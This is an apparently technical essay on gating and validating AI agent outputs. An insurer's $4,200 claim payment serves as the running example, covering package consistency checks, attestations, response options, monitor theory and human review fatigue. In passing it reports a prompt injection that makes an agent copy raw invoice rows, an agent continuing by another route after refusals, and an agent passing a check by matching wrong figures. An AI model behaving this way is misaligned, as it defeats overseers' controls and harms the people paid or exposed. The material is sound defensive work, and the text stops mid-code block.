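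The limits that AP2 relies on must also be present and correct. Louck and colleagues found that one of the two sample shopping agents left them empty. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to the same version of the protocol and rates eight as high. In one of its demonstrations, a user who wants to spend $50 approves a limit of $80 because the merchant's terms make the difference look like a normal allowance.

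They recommend that the approval screen, which no language model controls, show the exact maximum and state clearly if there is no restriction on who may receive the money. It should reject a maximum above the user's own limit and sign only the bytes it displayed. For an $8,000 payment, the insurer can apply this by showing the claims manager the amount and account number from the payment instruction itself, not the agent's summary.

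## Checking a deliverable made of several files

In July 2026, DRSS, a system that uses agents to produce research reports, released a package that contradicted itself. The ledger of findings supported 60 points and a failed certificate, but the report showed 100 points and a gold rating. Every file had passed its own check. *Beyond Object Validation* describes the case and uses it to develop a way to check a package as a whole.

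DRSS already had a consistency audit, but it missed the contradiction. The checking program shared code and assumptions with the program that generated the release, so both could make the same mistake. The tests examined individual functions and never opened the finished files together. The software also matched findings to certificates by their position in a list or by fragments of text rather than by fixed identifiers.

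*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found similar faults. It tested seven agent systems on 11 professional projects, such as an audit and a financial review, with 150 subtasks in total. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower out of 100 on the final package than on the subtasks. Contradictions don't explain the whole gap, because the final package had to meet extra criteria, but the systems scored only 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files.

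In one project, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent wrote the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule used for later calculations.

### The package as a graph

The SIP-RC (Schema-SIP Relational Conformance) model in *Beyond Object Validation* represents a release as a graph. The nodes are files, approvals and policies, each with a type, a fixed version and a digest. The arrows between them, called edges, are relations such as "supports", "renders" or "authorized by". In DRSS, the ledger led to a decision, the certificate summarised that decision, and the report rendered the certificate for readers, but the last of these relations was the only one broken.

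A release G conforms if it meets this condition:

Conform(G) = (C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) ∧ (R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₖ) ∧ Publishable(G)

Each C is a check on one file, each R is a check on a relation, and Publishable stands for permission to publish. DRSS proves that the file checks alone are not enough. Every C was true, but the R for the certificate and the report was false, so Conform was false. Stricter file checks would not have helped, because 60 and 100 are both valid scores and the report alone doesn't show which one is right.

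The same happens to the insurer if the letter and the sheet state $4,200 and the payment instruction states $4,700:

| Check | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every clause is on the approved list | Letter | True |
| The figures add up | Sheet | True |
| The amount is at most $5,000 | Payment | True |
| Letter and sheet state one amount | Letter, sheet | True |
| Sheet and payment state one amount | Sheet, payment | False |
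| The account belongs to the person addressed | Letter, payment, customer records | True |

Relations don't have to be equalities. SIP-RC counts two copies of the same invoice as one piece of evidence, and doesn't let a report present stored data as live. Schema Docs, a document-exchange product by the same author, checks that a spreadsheet's stored values agree with what it displays. If a cell in the insurer's spreadsheet contains 4,199.60 but shows 4,200, a program and a customer would read different amounts.

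In a long document, the gate first has to find the figures that should agree. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) found that over 20% of the numerical facts in company disclosure documents appear more than once. Such a document contains thousands of figures, so checking every pair would take millions of comparisons. The insurer avoids this search by having the agent put each amount in a named field.

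If the figures exist only in prose, models can extract them and code can compare them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses this method on scientific papers. Two models from different companies separately list the numerical statements and where each one appears. Fixed functions then do the arithmetic, for example by adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total. A statement that only one model found goes on a list of unverified items. An amount on that list would give the insurer a reason to hold the letter.

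SIP-RC detects contradictions only in relations that somebody has declared. If the insurer's manifest links the letter to the sheet but not the sheet to the payment, the package with the $4,700 payment conforms.

### Recomputing the decision by a separate route

In DRSS, the program that generated the release also certified it. SIP-RC instead requires a validator to work out the decision again from the ledger L and the policy P:

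d* = f(L, P)

The release can pass only if the generator's decision d equals d*.

Suppose the plumber's invoice is for $4,700 and the customer's policy has a $500 deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. The validator subtracts the deductible in the policy record from the invoice total and gets $4,200. This result shows that the error is in the payment instruction, which the equal-sums rule can't show because it only checks whether the amounts match.

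Recomputing also catches errors that are repeated in every file. If the agent forgets the deductible from the start, the letter, the sheet and the payment will all state $4,700, and they will pass the equal-sums rule. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that several files may repeat the same unsupported value.

Agents sometimes produce files that conflict with their source records. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents in public-service scenarios and compared the figures in their files with the original data. In the open-ended scenarios, 1.4% of all runs ended with a file that contradicted the data, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, was 13.3%. The rate for the insurer's agent could therefore be far from the average.

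The validator's route is separate only if it doesn't call the generator's decision code, though both may use the same general software for reading files. If the insurer's validator used the agent's own function for subtracting deductibles, a bug in that function would affect both results. Even a separate route doesn't make the validator fully independent, since the same person may have written both programs. A validator written by a second author or run by an outside operator would provide stronger evidence.

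*FCP* (2026), which presents a method for verifying model output, concludes that passing checks are weak evidence when the same kind of system writes both the output and its checks. Doing the work separately may not solve this. In one coding task, the method approved three violated requirements because two separate translations of the request and all three models had interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way. If the insurer's policy doesn't make clear whether one deductible covers both the pipe and the floor, someone in the claims department should decide before anyone programs the validator.

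The insurer can recompute a sum because it follows from recorded facts and fixed rules. Deciding whether the customer neglected the pipe takes judgment, so the validator can only confirm that someone authorised to make that decision has recorded it.

### Failures that a high score can't offset

One DRSS package received a 100-point rating even though it contained no completed dossiers and had four gaps. SIP-RC prevents this by separating mandatory checks from the quality score:

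Accept(G) = (g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₘ) ∧ (q ≥ θ)

Each g is a mandatory check, q is the quality score, and θ is the lowest acceptable score. If any g is false, the gate rejects the package regardless of its score.

Suppose the insurer instead gave ten checks equal weight and released every package that scored at least 80%. The package with the $4,700 payment fails only the equal-sums check, so it would pass with 90%, and the insurer would pay $500 too much. If that check is mandatory, the gate blocks the package.

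Any mandatory check can block a package on its own, so adding more of them can block more good packages. If ten checks each wrongly block 1% of good packages, and their errors are independent, together they block nearly 10%. The insurer should therefore make checks mandatory mainly when they are deterministic or when they catch faults that are worse than a delay.

### Approving one file does not approve the package

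An approval in SIP-RC has a scope with two parts. The first is how far the decision reaches, for example from a single observation to a whole project. The second is how much the system may release, from one field to a public release. An approval permits an action only if the action falls within both parts.

Suppose a claims manager reads the letter, sees $4,200 and approves the wording. This approval covers only the letter, so it doesn't allow the gate to release the $4,700 payment or the whole package. To prevent an approval from being reused for other files, SIP-RC requires each approval to record the type of decision, the approver's role, the time, and the version and digest of the approved file.

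If the agent corrects the payment to $4,200, the manager's approval of the letter still stands because the letter hasn't changed. Any earlier approval of the whole package no longer matches its contents, so the manager has to renew it. SIP-RC also requires the system to publish exactly the bytes it checked.

Nobody has measured how many faults SIP-RC detects or how many good packages it wrongly blocks. *Beyond Object Validation* draws on three systems, all from the same author and research programme: DRSS, Schema Docs and a product that diagnoses brands' public presence. They show that such contradictions occur and that a working product can include some of the checks. A planned study would test the full model on 40 to 60 separate faults and on a system that somebody else maintains.

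### Collecting statements from independent checkers

To recompute a decision, a gate needs access to all the facts behind it. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that the agent instead collect signed attestations from the services that hold those facts. In the main example, an agent wants to deploy new software to a company's live system:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central gate, the hub, returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it needs.
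2. The agent contacts a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. Each signs its findings together with its name, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent, which has none of the services' private keys, passes the attestations to the hub.
4. The hub checks every signature against a registered public key. It also checks that each attestation carries the right identifier and hasn't expired, and that none is missing.
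5. The hub assembles the signed facts into one record. Nothing the agent merely claims goes into it.
6. Ordinary code applies the policy to this record.

Under the policy, the hub blocks deployment unless the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two people approved the change, no review comments remain open, and the scanner found no critical or high-severity weaknesses.

The insurer could similarly have its policy system attest that the customer's cover is active and has a $500 deductible, and have its accounts system attest that the bank account belongs to the customer. Neither system would have to give the gate access to its database.

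A faulty or compromised service can still send the hub a false statement with a valid signature. The facts may also change after the check, a risk that expiry times limit. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short ones for facts that can change suddenly. Collecting several attestations takes time, which may be acceptable for a large payment but too long for routine work. The proposal comes with a proof of concept but no measured error rates.

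The example has another gap when the deliverable is a package of files. The testing service signs the request's identifier and the test results, but no digest of the code it tested. Unless the identifier is tied to one version of the code, the tests and the security scan could cover different versions. The insurer should have each service sign the digests of the files it examined, and the policy should require those digests to match the package. The gate still has to compare the sums itself or use a service with access to all three files to compare them.

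### What in-toto and C2PA manifests establish

in-toto is a framework that protects the chain of steps by which developers produce software. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, explain why protecting each part separately is not enough. Attackers once redirected people who wanted to download the operating system Linux Mint to an altered copy. Every package inside the copy had a signature, but the copy as a whole went unverified.

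With in-toto, the project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps and who may perform each one. As in-toto's *Getting started* explains, the layout can also restrict which files a step may create, change or delete. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the digests of the files that went in and came out. Before using the product, the recipient checks four things:

- The layout has the owner's signature and has not expired.
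- Every step has a signed record from an authorised party.
- The files passed from step to step as the layout requires.
- Any additional inspections in the layout succeed.

Suppose one program produces the insurer's calculation sheet and another writes the letter from it. If the sheet's digest is the same in both records, the second program received the same sheet the first produced. But the records don't show whether the letter repeats the sheet's amount correctly. The insurer can add this comparison as an inspection, since *in-toto security self-assessment* (Torres-Arias and Cappos, 2019) leaves such requirements to each organisation. Torres-Arias and Cappos also note that someone who steals the key for a testing step can forge a passed test, although the damage is limited to what that step can affect.

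Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that three organisations' deployments of in-toto could address 83% to 100% of past attacks on software production. Those attacks involved tampering, so the estimate doesn't cover untampered files that are inconsistent with each other.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a specification for manifests that record the origin and editing history of digital content. Such a manifest contains digests of all or part of a file, so a recipient can detect later changes to the parts they cover. Since 2023, the specification has also supported collections of several files. A manifest for a collection could show that the insurer's letter, sheet and payment instruction belong to one package, but it would still be valid if their amounts differed.

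C2PA set this limit on purpose. Under the principles in its *Content Credentials*, the specification should cover only whether information about a file's history belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering, not whether that information is good or bad. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. For example, a valid manifest on a customer's photo of a burst pipe may show an insurer which camera signed the photo, but not whether the pipe is the customer's.

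In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification don't meet their own security goals. A manifest may leave parts of a file, such as a photo's location data, unprotected. Programs that verify manifests don't have to check whether a signing certificate has been revoked, and two certified programs can disagree about the same file. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures or legal evidence. An insurer that uses these manifests should at least check for revoked certificates itself and treat unprotected data as unverified.

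### Manifests of cited evidence

A file may also cite sources outside the package, as the insurer's letter cites policy clauses. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) outlines a way to check such citations. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents found by a search. The paper is a design study, and its performance figures are targets. Nobody has deployed the system or tested it with users.

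In this design, a manifest lists the approved documents with their digests, licences and levels of trust. A program computes a new digest from each pair of digests and repeats this until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final digest is its root. Proving that a document is on the list requires only the digests that connect it to the root, which is 16 digests for a list of 65,536 documents.

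The gate releases an answer only if at least two independent sources support it, the gate detects no contradiction, and every source is valid for the relevant place and date. Otherwise, the system declines to answer. A signed receipt records the evidence and the checks.

Le Ray measures the independence of the sources with a score:

independence = 1 − (pairs that share an origin) / (all pairs)

The score must be at least 0.70. If an answer has three sources and one relies on another, one of the three pairs shares an origin, so the score is about 0.67 and the answer fails. Adding a fourth, unrelated source makes six pairs and raises the score to about 0.83, so the answer passes this test even though the dependent pair is still there. The threshold is therefore stricter for short lists of sources than for long ones.

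Le Ray claims only that the receipt shows what the system checked, not that the approved sources are true. For the insurer, such a receipt could show that the letter's wording of clause B7 was on the approved list when the agent cited it. The claims department would still have to decide whether B7 covers a burst pipe.

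## Choosing the response: block, redact, warn, log or ask

When a check finds a fault, the gate can block the output or use a milder response, ranging from correcting the output to only recording the fault. If it blocked every faulty output, a stray phone number in a letter would delay a customer's payment.

| Response | What reaches the recipient | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
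|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing, or a standard message | The whole output | A false block stops good work | The agent tries another route |
| Redact | The output without certain parts | Disclosure of those parts | Lost information | It misses a part, or the context gives it away |
| Replace | The output with a corrected value | The wrong value | The gate must know the right value | It corrects one file but not the others |
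| Warn | The output with a notice | Only what the reader then avoids | The reader's attention | The reader ignores the notice |
| Log | The complete output | Nothing | Storage and reading time | Nobody reads the log in time |
| Return for repair | Nothing until a new version passes | The faulty version | Time and computation | The agent satisfies the check but leaves the fault |
| Hold for a person | Nothing until someone approves | Whatever the reviewer rejects | Delay and the reviewer's time | The reviewer approves out of habit |

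Logging alone does not stop a violation. If the insurer's gate only records that a $42,000 payment is over the limit, the bank still pays it. A log can show how often a rule would fire before anyone enforces it.

### Settings in existing products

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's service for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, offers three responses. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Block replaces the content with a preset message. Mask, available only in the sensitive information filter, replaces an identifier with a tag such as `{NAME}`. Detect leaves the content unchanged and reports the finding to the application.

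When a change fails a policy check, Kubernetes can respond with Deny, Warn or Audit. Deny refuses the change, Warn sends a warning to the program that requested it, and Audit adds the failure to the audit record. An operator can combine Warn with Audit but not with Deny, because Warn and Deny together would send the requester the same message twice. If an agent requested the change, the warning goes to the agent, and a person may never see it.

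*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oracle with four responses: allow, reflect, confirm and block. "Reflect" gives the agent feedback, and "confirm" pauses until the user approves. The developer chooses a response for each kind of violation. If several checks disagree about the same event, the system applies the strictest response, in the order block, confirm, reflect, allow. This rule is deterministic and requires no additional model.

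On six benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.1–30.9% to 4.2–8.8%, depending on the agent's model. Success on harmless tasks stayed within the range the researchers had set as acceptable. They also tested the system with groups of checks removed, but not individual responses, so the results don't show how much "reflect" or "confirm" contributed.

Letting the strictest response win has two drawbacks. Each added check can cause more false blocks, as with mandatory checks on a package. The order also puts "confirm" above "reflect", so a letter with both an ambiguous sentence and an obvious arithmetic error would go to a person before the agent had corrected the arithmetic. The insurer could have the agent correct the letter first and ask a person to review only the corrected version.

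### What each response can enforce

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, give a theory of such responses. They treat a monitor as a machine that reads a program's actions in order and passes on a possibly different sequence. They distinguish four kinds by what the machine can do:

- A truncation automaton can only stop the run.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the run continue.
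- An insertion automaton can add actions or stop the run.
- An edit automaton can both drop and add actions.

A monitor should be sound, meaning that everything it releases obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeys the policy. Missed violations break soundness, and false blocks break transparency. A monitor needs both properties because it could be sound by blocking everything, which would make it useless, or transparent by releasing everything, which would offer no protection.

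| Response | Kind of automaton | Sound if | Transparent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | Truncation | Everything already released obeys the policy | It never ends an acceptable run |
| Block one call and continue | Suppression | It blocks every forbidden call | It blocks no acceptable call |
| Add a warning | Insertion | The policy allows the output with the warning | The warning doesn't change what an acceptable output means |
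| Replace a name with a tag | Edit | It removes everything forbidden | It removes nothing acceptable |
| Log | None, since the output is unchanged | Every output was already acceptable | Always |

Adding text is sound when the rule requires something to be present. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, cable-car passengers must show a ticket, and showing it twice does no harm. A monitor can therefore insert a ticket check whenever someone boards. Similarly, the insurer's gate can add the appeal deadline to every letter that rejects a claim, even if some letters then state it twice. But adding a warning that the amount may be wrong doesn't make a $4,700 payment acceptable, because the equal-sums rule makes no exception for payments that carry one.

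Blocking can stop a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) classifies a gate that refuses one booking and lets the run continue as a suppression automaton. The failures that remain with such a gate are omissions. For example, if the insurer blocks a wrong payment and nobody follows up, the customer doesn't get paid.

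The gate can replace a wrong output with the right one if it can compute the right one. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a language model reports a logic solver's verdict, and an enforcer overwrites the model's conclusion with the one that follows from that verdict. The paper proves that a perfect detector of wrong conclusions exists exactly when a sound enforcer does, because both must be able to compute the right answer. The insurer's validator can calculate that the payment should be $4,200, so it can both detect and correct the $4,700. It can't work out whether the customer neglected the pipe, so it can't check or correct the agent's answer to that question.

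*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) shows how to generate correct suppression monitors automatically from a class of formal rules. One example rule forbids a server from accepting a new request before it has answered the last one. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes, but does not implement, an edit automaton that can drop a tool call, change its arguments or ask the user for confirmation.

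### Why holding the whole output helps

A gate that checks only the beginning of an output can enforce fewer rules than one that checks all of it. Suppose a letter that mentions an exclusion must also mention the customer's right to appeal. The letter breaks this rule after the sentence about the exclusion, but a later sentence may fix this. A gate that decides sentence by sentence must either block letters that would have complied or risk delivering one that never mentions the right to appeal.

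Ligatti and colleagues prove this in general. If a program's actions are unrestricted and the monitor must let each acceptable action through before it sees the next, all four kinds of automaton can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violations no later action can repair, such as "never mention another customer's illness".

An edit automaton that may wait can enforce more policies, because it can hold back all actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy and then release them together. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs this way, provided a program can decide whether a given run satisfies it. A finished letter is finite, so a gate that holds the letter until it is complete can enforce the rule about appeals. Waiting doesn't help enforce "the letter must not mislead the customer", because no program can reliably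 decide whether even a complete letter is misleading.

Some gates can't hold an action and must decide on it immediately. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Such a gate can't enforce this rule. If it releases the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a run that would have obeyed the rule.

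The insurer can hold the payment until the letter is ready, unless the agent needs the bank's reference number to write the letter. In that case, the agent can leave a blank for the number, and code can fill it in once the bank has replied.

These proofs assume that the gate evaluates each rule correctly, but a model-based check often doesn't. Ray shows that, for a single decision on a fixed mix of outputs, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No combination of checks that uses the same information can do better. Giving the checker more information, such as the customer's record, may lower both rates.

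### A choice with invented costs

Suppose that releasing a violation costs the insurer $10,000, a false block costs $50 and a review by a person costs $5. For now, assume that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that an output breaks a rule, the expected costs are:

- Release: 10,000p
- Block: 50(1 − p)
- Review: 5

Blocking is cheaper than releasing when 50(1 − p) is less than 10,000p, which means when p is above about 0.5%. Review is cheaper than releasing when p is above 0.05%, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 90%. The insurer should therefore release outputs with p below 0.05%, block those with p above 90% and review the rest.

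The probability that a letter breaks the rule depends on whether the check flags it. Suppose one letter in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the check flags 90% of those letters and 3% of the acceptable ones. A flagged letter then has a 2.9% chance of breaking the rule, and an unflagged letter has a 0.01% chance. With these costs, the insurer should review the flagged letters and release the others. But about 97 of every 100 letters the reviewer sees will be acceptable, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

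The $10,000 should include harm to other people. If the insurer counts only its own losses, it will release too many letters that reveal a customer's illness.

### What redaction leaves behind

Redaction still gives the recipient most of the output, but it can miss an identifier, leave enough context to reveal who someone is, or remove something the recipient needs.

AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter for personally identifiable information (PII) that combines a machine-learning detector with patterns written by the developer. The detector looks for built-in types of data, such as names and bank account numbers. It depends on context, and AWS advises against giving it single words or short phrases, so it may miss a surname that appears alone in a cell of the insurer's calculation sheet.

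The guide doesn't report the filter's recall, which is the share of identifiers it finds, so the insurer has to measure it on its own documents. Even with high recall, many letters can still expose an identifier. If a filter finds 95% of identifiers and its misses are independent, it masks every identifier in a letter containing ten only about 60% of the time. At 99% recall, this rises to about 90%. For identifiers with a fixed format, such as claim numbers, matching an exact pattern is more reliable than using the detector.

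According to AWS, the filter also doesn't check the arguments of tool calls or the results that tools return. Any email address in a file that the agent writes with a tool therefore stays readable. The insurer could mask every name in its chat replies and still disclose the same names in letters that the agent saves this way.

Masking the output doesn't remove the original values from other places. The filter returns a trace containing each detected value in full, so that the application can use it. If the developer turns on logging of model requests, the log keeps the original request. Anyone who can read the trace or the log can see what the filter hid from the recipient.

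A redacted sentence can still identify someone from context. The built-in types include names, ages and health-service numbers, but not occupations or illnesses, and a town mentioned on its own doesn't count as an address. A filter could turn a sentence into "`{NAME}`, the dentist in Millbrook whose kitchen burned down in May". The filter would have worked as designed, but many people in Millbrook would know who this is. Higher recall for names wouldn't help. Preventing this would require removing the whole description at the gate or not giving the agent the other customer's file.

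Redaction can change the meaning of a message or make it unusable. Masking names in a letter turns "Ms Ortiz must repay Mr Lund" into "`{NAME}` must repay `{NAME}`". Numbered tags would distinguish the two people. Masking the account number in a payment instruction makes the payment impossible. Removing text can also remove a condition, so that "we will pay if your neighbour's insurer refuses" becomes an unconditional promise to pay.

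A redacted letter is a new output, so the gate must rerun its other checks. The insurer can reasonably redact a stray phone number, but it should block a paragraph about another customer's illness and never redact payment instructions.

### Asking a person

Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, which the calculation above ignored, and their accuracy depends heavily on what they see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

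In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each group of 20 saw a different screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
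| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated, for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer approved violations to 3.8 points more.

With a fallible reviewer, the expected cost of a review becomes:

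5 + 10,000mp + 50f(1 − p)

Here m is the share of violations the reviewer approves, and f is the share of acceptable outputs the reviewer rejects. For the flagged letters with a 2.9% chance of a violation, a perfect review costs $5 and blocking costs about $49. With the error rates from the best screen, a review costs about $82. At those error rates, review is cheaper than blocking only when the chance of a violation is below about 1.5%, compared with 90% for a perfect review. With the short description, a review of these letters costs about $169.

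These figures combine invented costs with results from unpaid volunteers, and trained claims managers may do better. But violations made up half of the requests in the experiment, and reviewers may pay less attention when violations are rare.

Several other sources suggest that attention fades. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue: people who click "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

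A test with known dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. According to an account of Anthropic's test by the software vendor Hyrax, people caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 937. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the result.

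The change also appears over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Some of the rise may reflect justified trust, since a higher approval rate alone doesn't show that more faults got through.

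Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

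Another group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. The two approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people in the second group were asked only about actions they had set to "ask". Some approvals were sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group did.

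People may also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

This suggests that the insurer should ask rarely, and about whole decisions. Hyrax notes that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual prompts. Plans may need more changes, but they also give the reviewer more to judge. A claims manager could therefore review the letter, sheet and payment together, on one screen that shows the amount, the recipient and the reason for the hold.

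Warnings probably work less well than approval requests. A request stops the work until someone responds, whereas a customer can overlook a notice at the bottom of a letter. The insurer should not rely on warnings to prevent unacceptable outcomes.

### Sending an output back for repair

Returning an output to the agent is useful when the fault is specific and easy to correct. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes how TRIAD, an earlier system, adds an "update" decision to the usual choice between proceeding and refusing. After an "update" decision, the agent receives written feedback and revises its plan. An early refusal can also save the rest of the task. Reddy and colleagues explain that their gates raised the success rate by stopping calls that would have silently and irreversibly corrupted the database.

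The gate has to withhold the faulty version while the agent repairs it. In MAS-Guard, the "reflect" response gives the agent feedback without blocking the action. That may be acceptable for a search, but not for a payment, since the feedback could arrive after the money has been sent.

The agent may also pass the check without correcting the fault. If the gate reports only that the amounts differ, the agent can change the letter and the sheet to $4,700 to match the wrong payment. The insurer's validator should therefore recompute the amount after every repair.

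A model-based check is less reliable when the agent can retry. Suppose the check misses 10% of violations, its errors are independent, and the agent keeps submitting letters that break the rule. The chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. The insurer might allow two repairs and then send the case to a person. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

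The limit should apply to the whole task, not to each tool. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant described refusing several requests, then watching the agent continue by another method and being unable to tell whether it was still within the intended limit. If the insurer's gate blocks a payment through one tool, trying to pay the same claim through another should count as a further attempt.

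### When the check gives no answer

A check may crash, take too long or lack the data it needs. The insurer has to choose a response to these errors separately, because they don't show whether the output breaks a rule.

Kubernetes has a separate setting for errors, called `failurePolicy`. Its default, Fail, treats an error like a broken rule, while Ignore lets the request continue. Under Fail, the response still depends on the choice between Deny, Warn and Audit. With Warn, an error only produces a warning. To refuse the request when an error occurs (fail closed), the operator needs both Fail and Deny.

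A third setting controls what happens when a rule's parameters are missing, such as the file that contains its limit. Kubernetes treats the missing file as a pass if the setting is Allow, and applies the setting for errors if it is Deny. If an insurer used similar software set to Allow, a strict payment rule could pass every payment because the file with the payment limit failed to load.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns a separate verdict, "unknown", when its record of where the data came from is incomplete, and the gate blocks unknown cases as well as violations. For one agent, this gate reduced the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

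Yan built a gate that instead asks the user when a rule is missing, the classifier fails or its confidence is low. In a simulation, asking about low-confidence results reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that the gate stopped or asked about from 4% to 7%. The classifier made the remaining errors with high confidence, so this fallback can't catch them.

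With the invented costs, failing open is cheaper than blocking only if the probability of a violation is below about 0.5%. Suppose the insurer's gate is down for an hour, during which the agent produces 1,000 outputs, one of which breaks a rule. Releasing them all costs $10,000, while blocking them all costs almost $50,000. But violations may be more common than usual when the gate is down. An attacker may have caused the failure to get something through, or the check may have crashed because an output was unusual. In either case, the probability of a violation could easily be above 0.5%.

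The insurer can often avoid this choice by holding the outputs until the gate works again. An hour's delay to a letter or payment probably costs much less than $50. A customer in a chat window won't wait that long, so the application can show a standard message saying an employee will reply.

Every check also needs a time limit, and the gate should treat a missed deadline as an error, not as a pass. The limit should be based on how long the check takes in practice. For example, five seconds would be too short for many of AWS's automated reasoning checks. Requests for human approval need a limit too. If no claims manager answers in time, the gate should keep the payment on hold and alert someone else. It should also reject an approval that arrives after the deadline, since the claim may have changed.

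## Delivering exactly what was approved, and keeping a record

Even if the gate approves the right output, the insurer can still deliver the wrong one, because time passes between the check and the delivery. When a claims manager has to approve a payment, this can take hours. Four things can change in the meantime:

- **The output.** The agent edits the letter, or a program generates it again.
- **The facts.** The customer withdraws the claim, or another employee pays it.
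- **The recipient.** The instruction says "the account on file", and someone updates the file.
- **The rules.** The claims department withdraws a clause that the letter cites.

The first kind of change occurred in DRSS, the research-report system whose files contradicted each other. According to *Beyond Object Validation*, a report changed after the manifest had recorded its digest, so the manifest no longer described the file in the package.

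*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested what happens when the effect of a call changes after it is approved. For example, an approved email to a mailing list may reach people who joined the list after the approval. In four simulated settings, language models proposed 1,377 valid actions. Approving the tool, the session or the call's arguments led to an unsafe, broader effect in 7.8% of cases. A program that showed the user the actual effect, and worked it out again just before execution, allowed no such effects. The researchers chose settings where such changes can happen, so the 7.8% figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

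Requiring that nothing had changed was also safe, but it blocked harmless cases. If the insurer tied an approval to the customer's whole record, a new phone number would stop the payment. The approval should depend only on the facts the rules use.

### From approval to delivery

The insurer can close most of this gap in five steps:

1. **Freeze the output.** The gate copies the letter, sheet and payment instruction to a place where the agent can't write. It also replaces "the account on file" with the actual account number.
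2. **Compute the digests.** The content manifest lists the digest of each part, and the manifest itself gets a digest.
3. **Bind the approval.** The signed approval names that digest, the recipient, the version of the rules and an expiry time. It also has a one-time number.
4. **Compare again at sending.** The gate recomputes the digests, confirms that the rules and the approval are still valid, and looks up the relevant facts again.
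5. **Publish in one indivisible step.** The recipient gets the whole package or nothing.

An approval for the burst pipe payment might look like this:

```
{
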